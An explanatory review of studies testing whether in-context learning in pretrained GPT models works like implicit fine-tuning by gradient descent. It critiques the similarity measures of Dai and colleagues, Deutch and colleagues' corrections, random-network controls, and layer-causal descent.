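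Asking a model how it makes its predictions doesn't help identify its method. On one curved function, Claude 3 Opus wrote out a linear regression and gave its result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54, but the formula it wrote comes to more than 3,600.

*Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) later found that most language models did much worse than specialised methods on small tables of data, and some did worse than always guessing the average. On Servo, a dataset on which Vacareanu and colleagues had ranked Claude 3 Opus fourth, most models did worse than basic linear regression. The ability to do regression from a prompt evidently varies a lot between models and set-ups, which makes it harder to argue that pretraining reliably installs a regression algorithm.

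The most recent of these studies, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), compares language models with Gaussian process regression. This method assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The researchers drew random functions from known kernels and gave up to 49 noisy examples to Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel. The models' errors were also well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest example.

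That second comparison is less impressive than it sounds. In the paper's settings, the functions and the noise each have a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero, the average of the functions, gives an error variance of 0.002. Copying a neighbour can't do better, because it adds the neighbour's noise to the target's.

Akata and colleagues also asked which kernel best fits the models' predictions. For functions of one variable, a kernel for very jagged functions fitted best, but it also fitted best when the predictions came from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. After they corrected for this bias, smoother kernels sometimes fitted better.

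Akata and colleagues did not include gradient descent among the methods they compared. If they had, the stopping point would have mattered, because gradient descent on a suitable loss converges to the average prediction of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. Telling the two apart would require comparing individual predictions with those of gradient descent stopped early, before it has fitted the examples.

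## The first comparison in pretrained models and its four similarity measures

Comparing a language model's answers with those of textbook methods shows, at most, which algorithm the answers resemble. Dai and colleagues were the first to test the strong version of the implicit gradient descent account directly, by comparing prompted GPT models with fine-tuned copies. They found some resemblance on all four of their measures, but most of their baselines were very easy to beat.

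### The experiment

The two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, came with fairseq, a software toolkit from Facebook's research lab. All six datasets are classification tasks. In SST-2, SST-5 and MR, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and SST-5 uses a five-step scale from "terrible" to "great". In Subj, the model classifies sentences as objective or subjective, and in AGNews it classifies news items by topic. In CB, it is given a short text and a statement, and predicts whether the text makes the statement true, false or neither.

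Dai and colleagues put up to 32 demonstrations in each prompt. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same demonstrations, in the same template and order. This fine-tuning made a single pass, with one gradient descent step per demonstration, and changed only the key and value matrices. The fine-tuned copy then answered the queries without demonstrations.

They chose the demonstrations and the fine-tuning learning rate by validation accuracy. For each task, they used seven random seeds to draw different sets of demonstrations and kept the set that worked best in the prompt. They also tried 36 learning rates for fine-tuning. On SST-5, none of the 36 improved the smaller model over zero-shot, so they searched more finely and settled on 0.00016. For AGNews the best rate was 0.2, more than a thousand times as large.

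The results below come from the same validation examples, so they are probably a little too good. This matters most for CB, which has only 56 examples. Fine-tuning also used demonstrations that Dai and colleagues had picked because they suited prompting.

| Dataset | Validation examples | 1.3B zero-shot | 1.3B fine-tuned | 1.3B prompted | 2.7B zero-shot | 2.7B fine-tuned | 2.7B prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
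| SST-2 | 872 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 95.0 |
| SST-5 | 1,101 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| MR | 1,066 | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 91.3 |
| Subj | 2,000 | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| AGNews | 7,600 | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 39.8 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| CB | 56 | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 |

These accuracies (in per cent) already fit poorly with the claim that prompting is implicit fine-tuning. On SST-2, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 22.2 points when it was given the demonstrations in the prompt and by 3.4 points when it was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Averaged over the six tasks, prompting raised accuracy by 20.2 points and fine-tuning by 8.8. Prompting gave higher accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In the other, the larger model on CB, it got one fewer example right than fine-tuning.

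A defender of the account could reply that implicit descent takes better steps than explicit descent. If so, step size alone can't be the reason, because the learning rate was tuned for each task. The two would have to differ in some other way, which makes "implicit fine-tuning" a looser description than it sounds. Dai and colleagues read the table more favourably, as showing that both methods help on these tasks.

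### Shared corrections

The first measure concerns the answers. Dai and colleagues call it "recall to finetuning prediction", or Rec2FTP. It starts from the queries that the model gets wrong zero-shot and right after fine-tuning, and asks how many of them prompting also gets right:

Rec2FTP = corrections made by both fine-tuning and prompting / all corrections made by fine-tuning

The average was 85.56% for the smaller model and 89.39% for the larger one. Dai and colleagues conclude that in-context learning covers most of the correct behaviour of fine-tuning. They give no baseline for this measure, although readers can estimate one from the accuracies.

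Take the smaller model on SST-2. Zero-shot, it gets 29.5% of the queries wrong, and with demonstrations it gets 7.3% wrong. Even if every one of the remaining errors was also an error before, prompting must have fixed errors on 22.2% of the queries, which is 75% of all zero-shot errors. In general, prompting fixes at least this share:

(prompted accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (100 − zero-shot accuracy)

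If fine-tuning's corrections were a random sample of the zero-shot errors, one would therefore expect a Rec2FTP of at least 75%, however prompting works. The actual score was 91.84%. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

| Dataset | 1.3B: minimum share fixed by prompting | 1.3B: Rec2FTP | 2.7B: minimum share fixed by prompting | 2.7B: Rec2FTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75% | 91.84% | 83% | 96.83% |
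| SST-5 | 9% | 66.67% | 17% | 71.60% |
| MR | 68% | 97.08% | 78% | 95.83% |
| Subj | 64% | 87.17% | 61% | 87.63% |
| AGNews | 61% | 83.08% | 67% | 84.44% |
| CB | 31% | 87.50% | 22% | 100.00% |

The scores are above the minimum everywhere, but the minimum assumes that prompting never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If prompting did this to only 5% of the correct answers on SST-2, it would have had to fix 87% of the errors to reach 92.7% accuracy, and most of the gap between the score and the minimum would disappear.

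The answers that fine-tuning corrects are also unlikely to be a random sample. A brief round of fine-tuning will mostly flip answers the model was nearly undecided about, and almost any other improvement would flip those too. We should therefore expect some excess over the minimum even from two unrelated methods, as long as both help.

CB is the most interesting case because the minimum is so low. The smaller model got 35 of the 56 queries wrong zero-shot, and the accuracies require prompting to have fixed only 11 of them. With these accuracies, a score of 87.5% means that prompting made either 14 of fine-tuning's 16 corrections or 21 of its 24. Prompting must therefore have fixed at least 14 of the 35 errors, or 40%, which is still far below 87.5%. So the two methods tended to fix the same examples.

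The two methods could fix the same examples without teaching the model the same thing. CB has three possible answers, and if the zero-shot model overuses one of them, any method that shifts it towards another will fix the examples where that other answer is correct. Two methods that push the model towards "False" would then agree closely, even if neither had taught it anything about inference. Counting how often each method gives each answer would help to distinguish this from agreement that comes from learning about inference.

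The low minimum for SST-5 is less informative in the smaller model, because fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 39.5%, a net gain of two examples out of 1,101. The score of 66.67% could mean that fine-tuning corrected as few as three examples and prompting corrected two of them. The unweighted average of 85.56% gives this result the same weight as the one for AGNews, which has 7,600 examples.

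Rec2FTP also measures only how many of fine-tuning's corrections prompting reproduces, not the reverse. On SST-2, the smaller model's score of 91.84% corresponds to 45 shared corrections out of 49, or to some multiple of these numbers. If 49 is the true count, fine-tuning also turned 20 right answers into wrong ones, which the measure ignores. Prompting fixed at least 193 errors, so fine-tuning would have reproduced fewer than a quarter of prompting's corrections.

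### Changes in the attention output

For the second measure, SimAOU, Dai and colleagues recorded the output of each attention layer at the last token of the query, where the model makes its prediction. They scaled these vectors to a standard length and compared the change caused by prompting with the change caused by fine-tuning:

SimAOU = cosine(h_prompted − h_zero-shot, h_fine-tuned − h_zero-shot)

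Here h is the scaled output of one layer. The average similarity over queries, layers and datasets was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, and single datasets ranged from 0.080 to 0.333. A baseline that replaced the fine-tuning change with a random one gave 0.002 for the smaller model and −0.001 for the larger one.

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.186 are about 79 degrees apart. At that angle, the part of the prompting change that lies along the fine-tuning direction has only about 3.5% of the change's squared length. If this average cosine is typical, prompting changes the attention output almost entirely in ways that fine-tuning does not.

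The random baseline does little to show whether 0.186 is high, because these vectors have a few thousand entries and two random directions in that space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* also points out that a random change usually makes a model worse, whereas prompting and fine-tuning both make it better. A fairer baseline would be another change that helps on the task for a different reason, such as adding a written instruction to the prompt.

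In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues also measured similarity in individual layers, using 50 validation examples from each dataset. The similarity fluctuated in the lower layers and tended to be higher and steadier in the upper ones. They took this as a sign that the effects of implicit descent accumulate as the model computes its answer. But any two methods that make the model output "Positive" have to produce similar states in the layers closest to the output, so one would expect much the same pattern without gradient descent.

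### Attention maps

The third measure, SimAM, compares where the model looks. For each attention head, Dai and colleagues took the last token's attention scores before the softmax. They left out the scores for the demonstrations, which the fine-tuned model does not see, and kept those for the query's own tokens. They then computed two cosine similarities:

SimAM before fine-tuning = cosine(m_prompted, m_zero-shot)

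SimAM after fine-tuning = cosine(m_prompted, m_fine-tuned)

Here m is the list of scores. If fine-tuning moves the model's attention towards that of the prompted model, the second number should be higher. This baseline is better than random noise because it compares the fine-tuned model with the model it started from. The average rose from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger one.

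More than half of each rise comes from AGNews:

| Dataset | 1.3B before | 1.3B after | 2.7B before | 2.7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.585 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| SST-5 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.380 | 0.492 |
| MR | 0.398 | 0.498 | 0.314 | 0.347 |
| Subj | 0.378 | 0.490 | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| AGNews | 0.152 | 0.496 | 0.172 | 0.485 |
| CB | 0.152 | 0.177 | 0.228 | 0.217 |

Without AGNews, the average gain falls from 0.104 to 0.056 in the smaller model and from 0.079 to 0.032 in the larger one. The learning rate for AGNews was 0.2 in both models, compared with 0.0005 and 0.007 for SST-2, so fine-tuning may have changed the attention maps much more for AGNews.

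The highest score is 0.687, for the larger model on SST-2, and it was also 0.687 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy from 71.4% to 76.9% but did not bring its attention closer to that of the prompted model. On CB, fine-tuning moved the larger model's attention slightly further away.

The averages seem reproducible. When Deutch and colleagues reran the comparison with the smaller model, they got 0.187 for SimAOU and 0.435 for SimAM, although they found flaws in how both measures are constructed. They add that the choice of datasets is narrow and that CB is small enough to make the results unstable.

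### Attention to the training tokens

The last measure comes from the dual form, in which a trained linear layer's response to a new input depends on the dot product of that input with each training input. Dai and colleagues treat these dot products as the fine-tuned model's attention to its training data. They recorded the attention queries of all the training tokens during fine-tuning, took the dot product of each with the attention query of the last token in the test example, and summed the results over the heads in a layer. For the prompted model, they used the ordinary attention weights on the demonstration tokens, also summed over the heads in a layer.

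This gives two scores for each of the N training tokens, and Kendall's rank correlation measures how far the two rankings agree:

Kendall = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (N(N − 1)/2)

For example, suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the prompted model, and dot products of 9, 4 and 6. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Dai and colleagues found average correlations of 0.193 and 0.214, compared with zero for random attention weights. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

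This number has little to do with fine-tuning. The dot products contain no gradients, errors or weight changes. Fine-tuning did not change the matrices that produce attention queries, so it could affect the dot products only by altering the hidden states that reach those matrices. A model that had not been fine-tuned would probably give a similar correlation. The measure mainly compares two ways of scoring the same tokens within one model. Some agreement between them is unsurprising, since both scores depend on what the tokens are, while random weights do not.

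It is also the wrong dot product for the fine-tuning in which Dai and colleagues trained the key and value matrices, whose inputs are hidden states. By the dual form, a training token's influence on either matrix depends on dot products of hidden states. Attention queries would be the right inputs only if fine-tuning had directly trained the matrix M₀, which the model does not store.

### Momentum attention

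Dai and colleagues also tried to use their theory to build a better model. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, where each step follows a weighted sum of past gradients in which recent ones count most. If attention values are gradients of a kind, something similar might improve attention. At position t in the text, they added a weighted sum of the earlier values to the usual output:

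momentum attention = ordinary attention + Σ ηᵗ⁻ⁱ vᵢ, summed over the earlier positions i

The constant η is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, for example, the layer adds half of the previous token's value, a quarter of the one before that, and so on.

Dai and colleagues trained two models of 350 million parameters from scratch, one with the extra term and one without. On validation texts of 1,024 tokens, the term lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.14 to 15.02. With up to 32 demonstrations, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. Accuracy improved on every task, from 0.3 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 6.3 points on IMDB film reviews. They count this as further support for their view of attention.

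The extra term also has the much simpler effect of giving recent tokens more influence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a recency bias was already known to help language models. They cite *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), in which Press, Smith and Lewis replaced the usual encoding of word positions with a penalty subtracted from each attention score, proportional to the distance between the two tokens. On a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, with inputs of 3,072 tokens, perplexity fell from 18.67 to 17.60. Press and colleagues got this improvement without appealing to gradient descent. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), a fixed recency bias meant to imitate human forgetting also helped a small GPT-2-style model of about 14 million parameters.

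The link to momentum is weak. In the dual form, the gradient for each token is the product of its value and its key, but the extra term has no keys, so it adds the same vector whatever the current token's attention query is. *Momentum Transformer* (2022), which appeared a few months earlier, followed the analogy more closely by treating the key–value products of linear attention as the gradients.

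Momentum of that kind gives older tokens more weight, because each gradient keeps contributing to later steps. With a decay of 0.5, the newest token's product counts once, the one before it 1.5 times, the one before that 1.75 times, and the oldest almost twice. The experiment has a recency bias because it adds a single weighted sum of values to the output, whereas real momentum would accumulate such sums from step to step.

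*Momentum Attention* (2026) defines momentum as the difference between successive tokens' queries and keys. It reports that smoothing with a moving average cut accuracy from 49.4% to 9.5%, no better than ordinary attention. This result does not bear on a moving average of values, so it does not contradict the experiment.

Testing whether the analogy with gradient descent contributed anything would require a third model with an equally strong recency bias of another kind, such as a distance penalty on the attention scores. Dai and colleagues compared only two models, one with the extra term and one without. Under their theory, the model without the term also performs gradient descent, so its lower accuracy can't show whether ordinary attention does.

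## Corrected similarity measures and the untrained-model control

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning on the smaller of Dai and colleagues' two models, with the same six datasets and three random seeds. They found mistakes in the formulas for SimAOU, which compares changes in the attention output, and SimAM, which compares attention maps. They also ran the comparison on networks with random weights, which cannot learn in context. These networks usually scored as high as the trained model on SimAOU.

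### How scaling makes unrelated changes look similar

If prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention output in unrelated directions, SimAOU should be zero. But Dai and colleagues scaled each output vector to a standard length before subtracting, which can make the score positive even when the changes are unrelated.

Deutch and colleagues show this with an example. Let z be the zero-shot output. Suppose prompting adds a random vector r to it and fine-tuning adds another random vector r′, each with three times the squared length of z. In a space with many dimensions, the three vectors are almost perpendicular, so the true similarity of the two changes is 0. By Pythagoras' theorem,

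‖z + r‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖r‖² = 4‖z‖²

so the new output is twice as long as the old one, and the same goes for z + r′. Scaling to length 1 therefore divides the new outputs by 2‖z‖ but the old one by ‖z‖. The change from prompting becomes

(z + r)/(2‖z‖) − z/‖z‖ = (r − z)/(2‖z‖)

and the change from fine-tuning becomes (r′ − z)/(2‖z‖). Both now contain −z. The dot product of r − z and r′ − z is ‖z‖², because all the other terms are zero, and each of the two vectors has length 2‖z‖. Hence

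cosine = ‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ × 2‖z‖) = 1/4

Scaling puts all the outputs on a sphere. A straight line from z to any other point on the sphere runs partly inward, so two such lines share an inward component even if their directions along the surface are perpendicular.

The error grows with the size of the random changes. If each change makes the output s times as long, the same calculation gives a cosine of (1 − 1/s)/2. The cosine is about 0.02 when the changes have a tenth of the squared length of z, about 0.15 when they are as long as z, and approaches 0.5 when they are very large. Random changes with about one and a half times the squared length of z would be enough to produce the smaller model's entire average of 0.187.

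Dai and colleagues' random baseline could not reveal the problem because it compared the change caused by prompting to a randomly generated change. The random change has no built-in −z component, so the similarity stayed near zero.

The corrected measure subtracts the vectors without scaling them first. This lowered the score on every dataset, for example from 0.18 to 0.06 on Subj and from 0.22 to 0.17 on MR, and the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. A cosine of 0.102 means the prompting and fine-tuning changes are about 84 degrees apart. Only about 1% of the squared length of the prompting change lies along the fine-tuning direction, compared with 3.5% before the correction.

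### Comparing changes in attention

SimAM has a different flaw. It compares the attention scores of the prompted and fine-tuned models, which may be similar only because both sets remain close to the zero-shot scores they started from.

Suppose a head's zero-shot scores for three tokens are (10, 0, 0), and prompting changes them to (10, 2, 0). If fine-tuning changes them to (10, 0, 2), it raises the score of a different token, but the cosine between the prompted and fine-tuned scores is still 0.96. If fine-tuning instead changes them to (10, 20, 0), it moves them in the same direction as prompting but ten times as far, and the cosine is only 0.61.

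Deutch and colleagues therefore compare the changes:

SimAM-delta = cosine(m_prompted − m_zero-shot, m_fine-tuned − m_zero-shot)

where m is again the list of attention scores before the softmax. In the example, SimAM-delta is 0 for the first kind of fine-tuning and 1 for the second. They argue that the size of a change should not matter much, because one can alter it through the learning rate. That is a practical concern here, since the learning rate differed so much between datasets.

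The average SimAM was 0.435 and the average SimAM-delta was 0.267. On SST-2, the score fell from 0.59 with SimAM to 0.15 with SimAM-delta, because most of the original score came from the shared starting point. The scores for AGNews and CB rose slightly. AGNews had by far the highest SimAM-delta, at 0.50, and without it the average SimAM-delta was 0.22.

SimAM-delta has a weakness too, because it can be high even when fine-tuning doesn't change the attention weights. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect on the weights. If fine-tuning does this and prompting also happens to raise all of the query tokens' scores, SimAM-delta will be high.

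This could easily happen in a transformer. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that hidden states in many transformers point in similar directions, and that even untrained blocks tend to produce such states. When hidden states are alike, a change to the key matrix moves all the keys similarly and so shifts all the scores by similar amounts. Subtracting the average change in each head before computing the cosine would remove this shared shift.

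### The comparison with untrained networks

In-context learning appears only through pretraining, so if a network with random weights gets the same similarity scores as a trained one, the scores can't be evidence that pretraining has produced an internal optimiser. Deutch and colleagues tested two such networks with the architecture of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. One was entirely untrained. The other had random weights except for the trained model's embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output, and its layer norms, which rescale hidden states between operations.

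They put demonstrations in each network's prompt, fine-tuned a copy on the same demonstrations, and compared the changes as before. They report the results for five of the six datasets, leaving out AGNews:

| Measure | Dataset | Trained | Only embeddings and layer norms trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAOU | SST-2 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.00 |
| SimAOU | SST-5 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
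| SimAOU | MR | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| SimAOU | Subj | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| SimAOU | CB | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| SimAM-delta | SST-2 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| SimAM-delta | SST-5 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| SimAM-delta | MR | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
| SimAM-delta | Subj | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
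| SimAM-delta | CB | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.10 | 0.26 ± 0.05 |

On SimAOU, the untrained network matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets. The trained network scored clearly higher on the fifth, CB, but that is the smallest dataset. Both networks averaged about 0.09, and the network with trained embeddings averaged 0.12.

The SimAM-delta results are mixed, but the trained model averages 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the untrained network and 0.10 for the network with only its embeddings trained. Deutch and colleagues summarize their results as showing that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which fits SimAOU but not SimAM-delta.

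Most of the trained model's lead over the fully untrained network comes from SST-5. Without that dataset, the trained model averages 0.20 and the untrained one 0.18. It is awkward for the implicit fine-tuning account that its best evidence comes from SST-5, because in Dai and colleagues' experiment prompting helped the smaller model on that dataset but fine-tuning hardly did. Any similarity between the two processes' effects on attention therefore probably doesn't explain why the demonstrations were useful.

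SimAOU also relates more directly to the model's answer. Deutch and colleagues note that the attention output feeds directly into the hidden states from which the model predicts, while the attention scores affect the prediction only through that output. The trained model therefore has its advantage on the less direct measure, which compares attention scores.

### What a cosine of 0.1 can mean

A cosine of 0.1 is small but well above chance, so the corrected scores reflect some real overlap between the two changes. Such overlap also appears in untrained networks, so it can arise without in-context learning.

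*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a general problem in research on how neural networks work internally. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparent responses. In the simplest cases, a stricter statistical test removes the false result. The problem is harder when an effect is large compared with chance but not with a random network, as with SimAOU.

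One reason for such effects is that a random network's hidden states still carry information about its input. In an example from the same work, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from the hidden states of a language model with random weights. Those states depended on the words in the review, even though the model had never learned what the words meant. In Deutch and colleagues' experiment, the demonstrations and the query often share vocabulary and always share a template. Prompting and fine-tuning might therefore move a random network's outputs in related directions just because both use the same text. Deutch and colleagues do not test this or any other explanation for the untrained scores.

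A low cosine is also hard to interpret, because prompting and fine-tuning could have very similar effects on the answers even with a cosine of only 0.1. Suppose each moves a hidden state 1 unit towards the answer "Positive" and 3 units in a direction that has no effect on the answer, and that this second direction for prompting is perpendicular to the one for fine-tuning. The cosine of the two changes is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but both methods change the answer equally.

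The scores would also be easier to interpret if we knew how high they could realistically get. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs on different demonstrations from the same dataset won't produce identical changes. If the cosine between those changes were 0.9, a score of 0.1 for prompting would be strong evidence against the account, but if it were 0.15, the same score would be close to what fine-tuning itself achieves. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Deutch and colleagues report this comparison.

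### What random networks leave open

Deutch and colleagues call their result strong evidence against the strong version of the account, in which the implicit descent acts on the language model's own weights. The control alone does not show that much, because a trained model could score 0.1 by running something like gradient descent even if an untrained model could get the same score from shared vocabulary. The control does seriously weaken the case for the account, because SimAOU no longer counts as evidence for it.

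The low corrected scores are more direct evidence against the strong version of the account. If prompting changed the model as fine-tuning does, we would expect the two changes to be less than 84 degrees apart. A defender could answer that the implicit descent happens in only a few layers, which Deutch and colleagues accept is possible. They also tested only one model, and four of their six datasets involve film reviews or judgements of subjectivity, so the scores might differ on tasks such as translation or arithmetic.

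Random networks can also be a misleading standard of comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (tools that break hidden states down into simpler features), includes a test on which the autoencoders scored higher when the underlying language model was random. *SAEBench* cautions against reading much into this, because the classifiers used in the test were far less accurate on the random model. Cosines don't depend on classifier accuracy, but the comparison can still mislead. An untrained network has no useful predictions to refine, so its gradients on the demonstrations may have little in common with those of a trained model.

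Still, some measures of learned computation do pass this kind of control, giving different results for trained and random networks. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how strongly each feature of a layer's output depends on each feature of its input, and found far fewer strong dependencies in trained transformers than in copies with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that different kinds of randomisation test different things. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in Deutch and colleagues' second network, tests whether the similarity is already present in how the model represents words. One could also use a checkpoint from early in pretraining, when the model has learned a lot about language but can't yet learn from demonstrations.

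A third option is to keep the fully trained model but mismatch the data, comparing the effect of film-review demonstrations in the prompt with that of fine-tuning on news topics. If the cosine stayed at 0.1, the similarity would not come from learning the task.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have repeated the corrected comparison on another language model. *The Alchemy of Thought* cites the conflict between Deutch and colleagues' results and the toy studies, but compares only models' answers. It gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B up to 30 demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query. The models' answers agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, which represented gradient descent.

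Agreement was closest on datasets where all the methods did about equally well. On AG News with 20 demonstrations, each of the language models and classifiers answered 88% or 89% of the queries correctly, so any two of them had to agree on at least 76%. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement that arises because both methods are usually right. On SST-2 with ten demonstrations, the language models reached 90% to 93% and the classifiers only 72% and 73%, evidently because the language models relied on what they had learned about sentiment in pretraining.

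Dherin and colleagues make an internal comparison only in their regression transformer, where the implicit weight changes and actual fine-tuning also lowered the error on new queries similarly.

The high cosine they found between implicit changes and fine-tuning gradients may be partly built in. The implicit change is an outer product uaᵀ, where a is the attention output for the query. The gradient from a single token is an outer product too, u′a′ᵀ, where a′ is that token's attention output. The cosine between two outer products is

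cosine(u, u′) × cosine(a, a′)

If the attention outputs all point in similar directions, the second factor is close to 1 regardless of what the model has learned. But the overall score is high only if the first factor is also high, so this can't fully explain a high score. Running the same comparison on an untrained transformer would show how much of the alignment remains without training.

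## How information moves between layers in the two processes

In a forward pass, each layer uses only what the layers below it have produced. In fine-tuning, each layer's update also depends on the layers above it, because backpropagation carries the output error down through every layer. Deutch and colleagues call the restriction on the forward pass "layer causality". This difference is a reason, independent of any similarity score, to doubt the strong version of the account.

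Take a network of three layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. The input is 1, the target is 2 and the weights are 1, 1 and 3, so the network answers 3, which is too high by 1. To get the gradient for the second weight, backpropagation multiplies this error by the third weight and by the input to layer 2:

(3 − 2) × 3 × 1 = 3

A gradient step therefore lowers the second weight. If the third weight were 1, the network would output 1, which is too low. The gradient would be (1 − 2) × 1 × 1 = −1, and the step would raise the second weight. Layers 1 and 2 compute the same numbers in both cases, so those numbers can't determine which way the second weight should move.

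When a GPT model reads demonstrations, each layer receives information only from the layers below it. In Dai and colleagues' analogy, the attention values in layer 2 take the place of backpropagated errors, but they depend only on layer 1's output and layer 2's own weights. The same limit applies when the model processes later tokens, because layer 2 uses layer 1's output for earlier tokens, never layer 3's. If the demonstrations are film reviews, for example, the model's final prediction for the first review never reaches layer 2, even when the model is processing the third.

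Pretraining could in principle get around this, since the upper layers' weights are the same for every prompt. Layer 2 could contain a fixed copy of the third weight, work out the final answer early and compare it with the target. Deutch and colleagues reply that a layer able to approximate the last layer's error would be a better predictor than the last layer. That isn't quite right for demonstrations. Their answers are in the prompt, so layer 2 would only have to match the last layer's prediction. But if layer 2 could do that, the layers in between would be largely unnecessary.

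The exact weight patches for Gemma models satisfy layer causality. The algorithm in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* first runs the model with the full context and records each layer's output. It then patches the layers from the bottom up, so that each one reproduces its recorded output without the context. No step requires an error from a higher layer, so these patches are a different kind of weight change from fine-tuning updates.

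### Layer-causal gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues asked whether a form of gradient descent that respects layer causality would resemble prompting more closely. In their version, each layer learns from an error of its own:

1. The model reads a demonstration as usual.
2. After every attention layer, the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into token scores, turns that layer's output into a prediction of the next token.
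3. A loss compares each of these predictions with the actual next token.
4. Each loss changes only the key and value matrices of its own layer. A "stop-gradient" operation treats the layer's inputs as constants, so no error passes to the layers below.

The summed loss is

Σᵢ Σₗ CE(U(ĥᵢₗ), eᵢ₊₁)

where i runs over all tokens but the last and l over all layers. ĥᵢₗ is the output of attention layer l at token i, with the layer's inputs held constant, and U is the frozen output matrix. The cross-entropy CE is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to the next token, eᵢ₊₁. Deutch and colleagues justify reading predictions from intermediate layers by the hypothesis that language models refine one running prediction from layer to layer.

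In the three-layer example, suppose each layer's output is compared directly with the target of 2. Layer 2 outputs 1, so the gradient for its weight is −1 whatever the third weight is. The step therefore raises the second weight even when the network's final output is already too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on all three weights moves the final output from 3 to about 3.5, further from the target. Layer-causal descent can thus increase the error where ordinary descent would reduce it. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in language models, whose lower layers never learned to produce predictions directly.

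### Similarity to prompting

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the corrected SimAOU between fine-tuning and prompting, averaged over the usual six datasets, rose from 0.102 with ordinary descent to 0.167 with layer-causal descent. Even with layer-causal descent, the changes from prompting and fine-tuning were about 80 degrees apart. Before the correction, the averages were 0.187 and 0.279. That larger gap was probably partly an artefact, because the scaling error grows with the size of the changes and layer-causal descent produces larger gradients.

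The attention scores give a less consistent picture:

| Dataset | SimAM-delta, ordinary | SimAM-delta, layer-causal | SimAM, ordinary | SimAM, layer-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SST-5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| MR | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Subj | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| AGNews | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| CB | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
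| Average | 0.267 | 0.336 | 0.435 | 0.283 |

SimAM-delta, which compares the changes in attention, is higher for the layer-causal version on every dataset except AGNews. Deutch and colleagues suspect that AGNews is an exception because its texts are too long for the model's context. Raw SimAM, which compares the attention scores themselves, fell on every dataset. On MR, Subj, AGNews and CB, it fell below the values that Dai and colleagues had measured for the same model before any fine-tuning, so layer-causal descent left the model's attention less like the prompted model's than it had been at the start.

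Both results would make sense if layer-causal descent moved the scores in a slightly better direction but much too far. Ordinary backpropagation usually shrinks gradients as they pass down to the lower layers, whereas layer-causal descent gives those layers full-size gradients. Both methods used the learning rates that Dai and colleagues had chosen for ordinary fine-tuning. On Subj, SimAM rose from 0.27 to 0.42 when Deutch and colleagues capped the layer-causal gradients at a value they picked by hand. SimAM was 0.38 without fine-tuning and 0.49 after ordinary fine-tuning.

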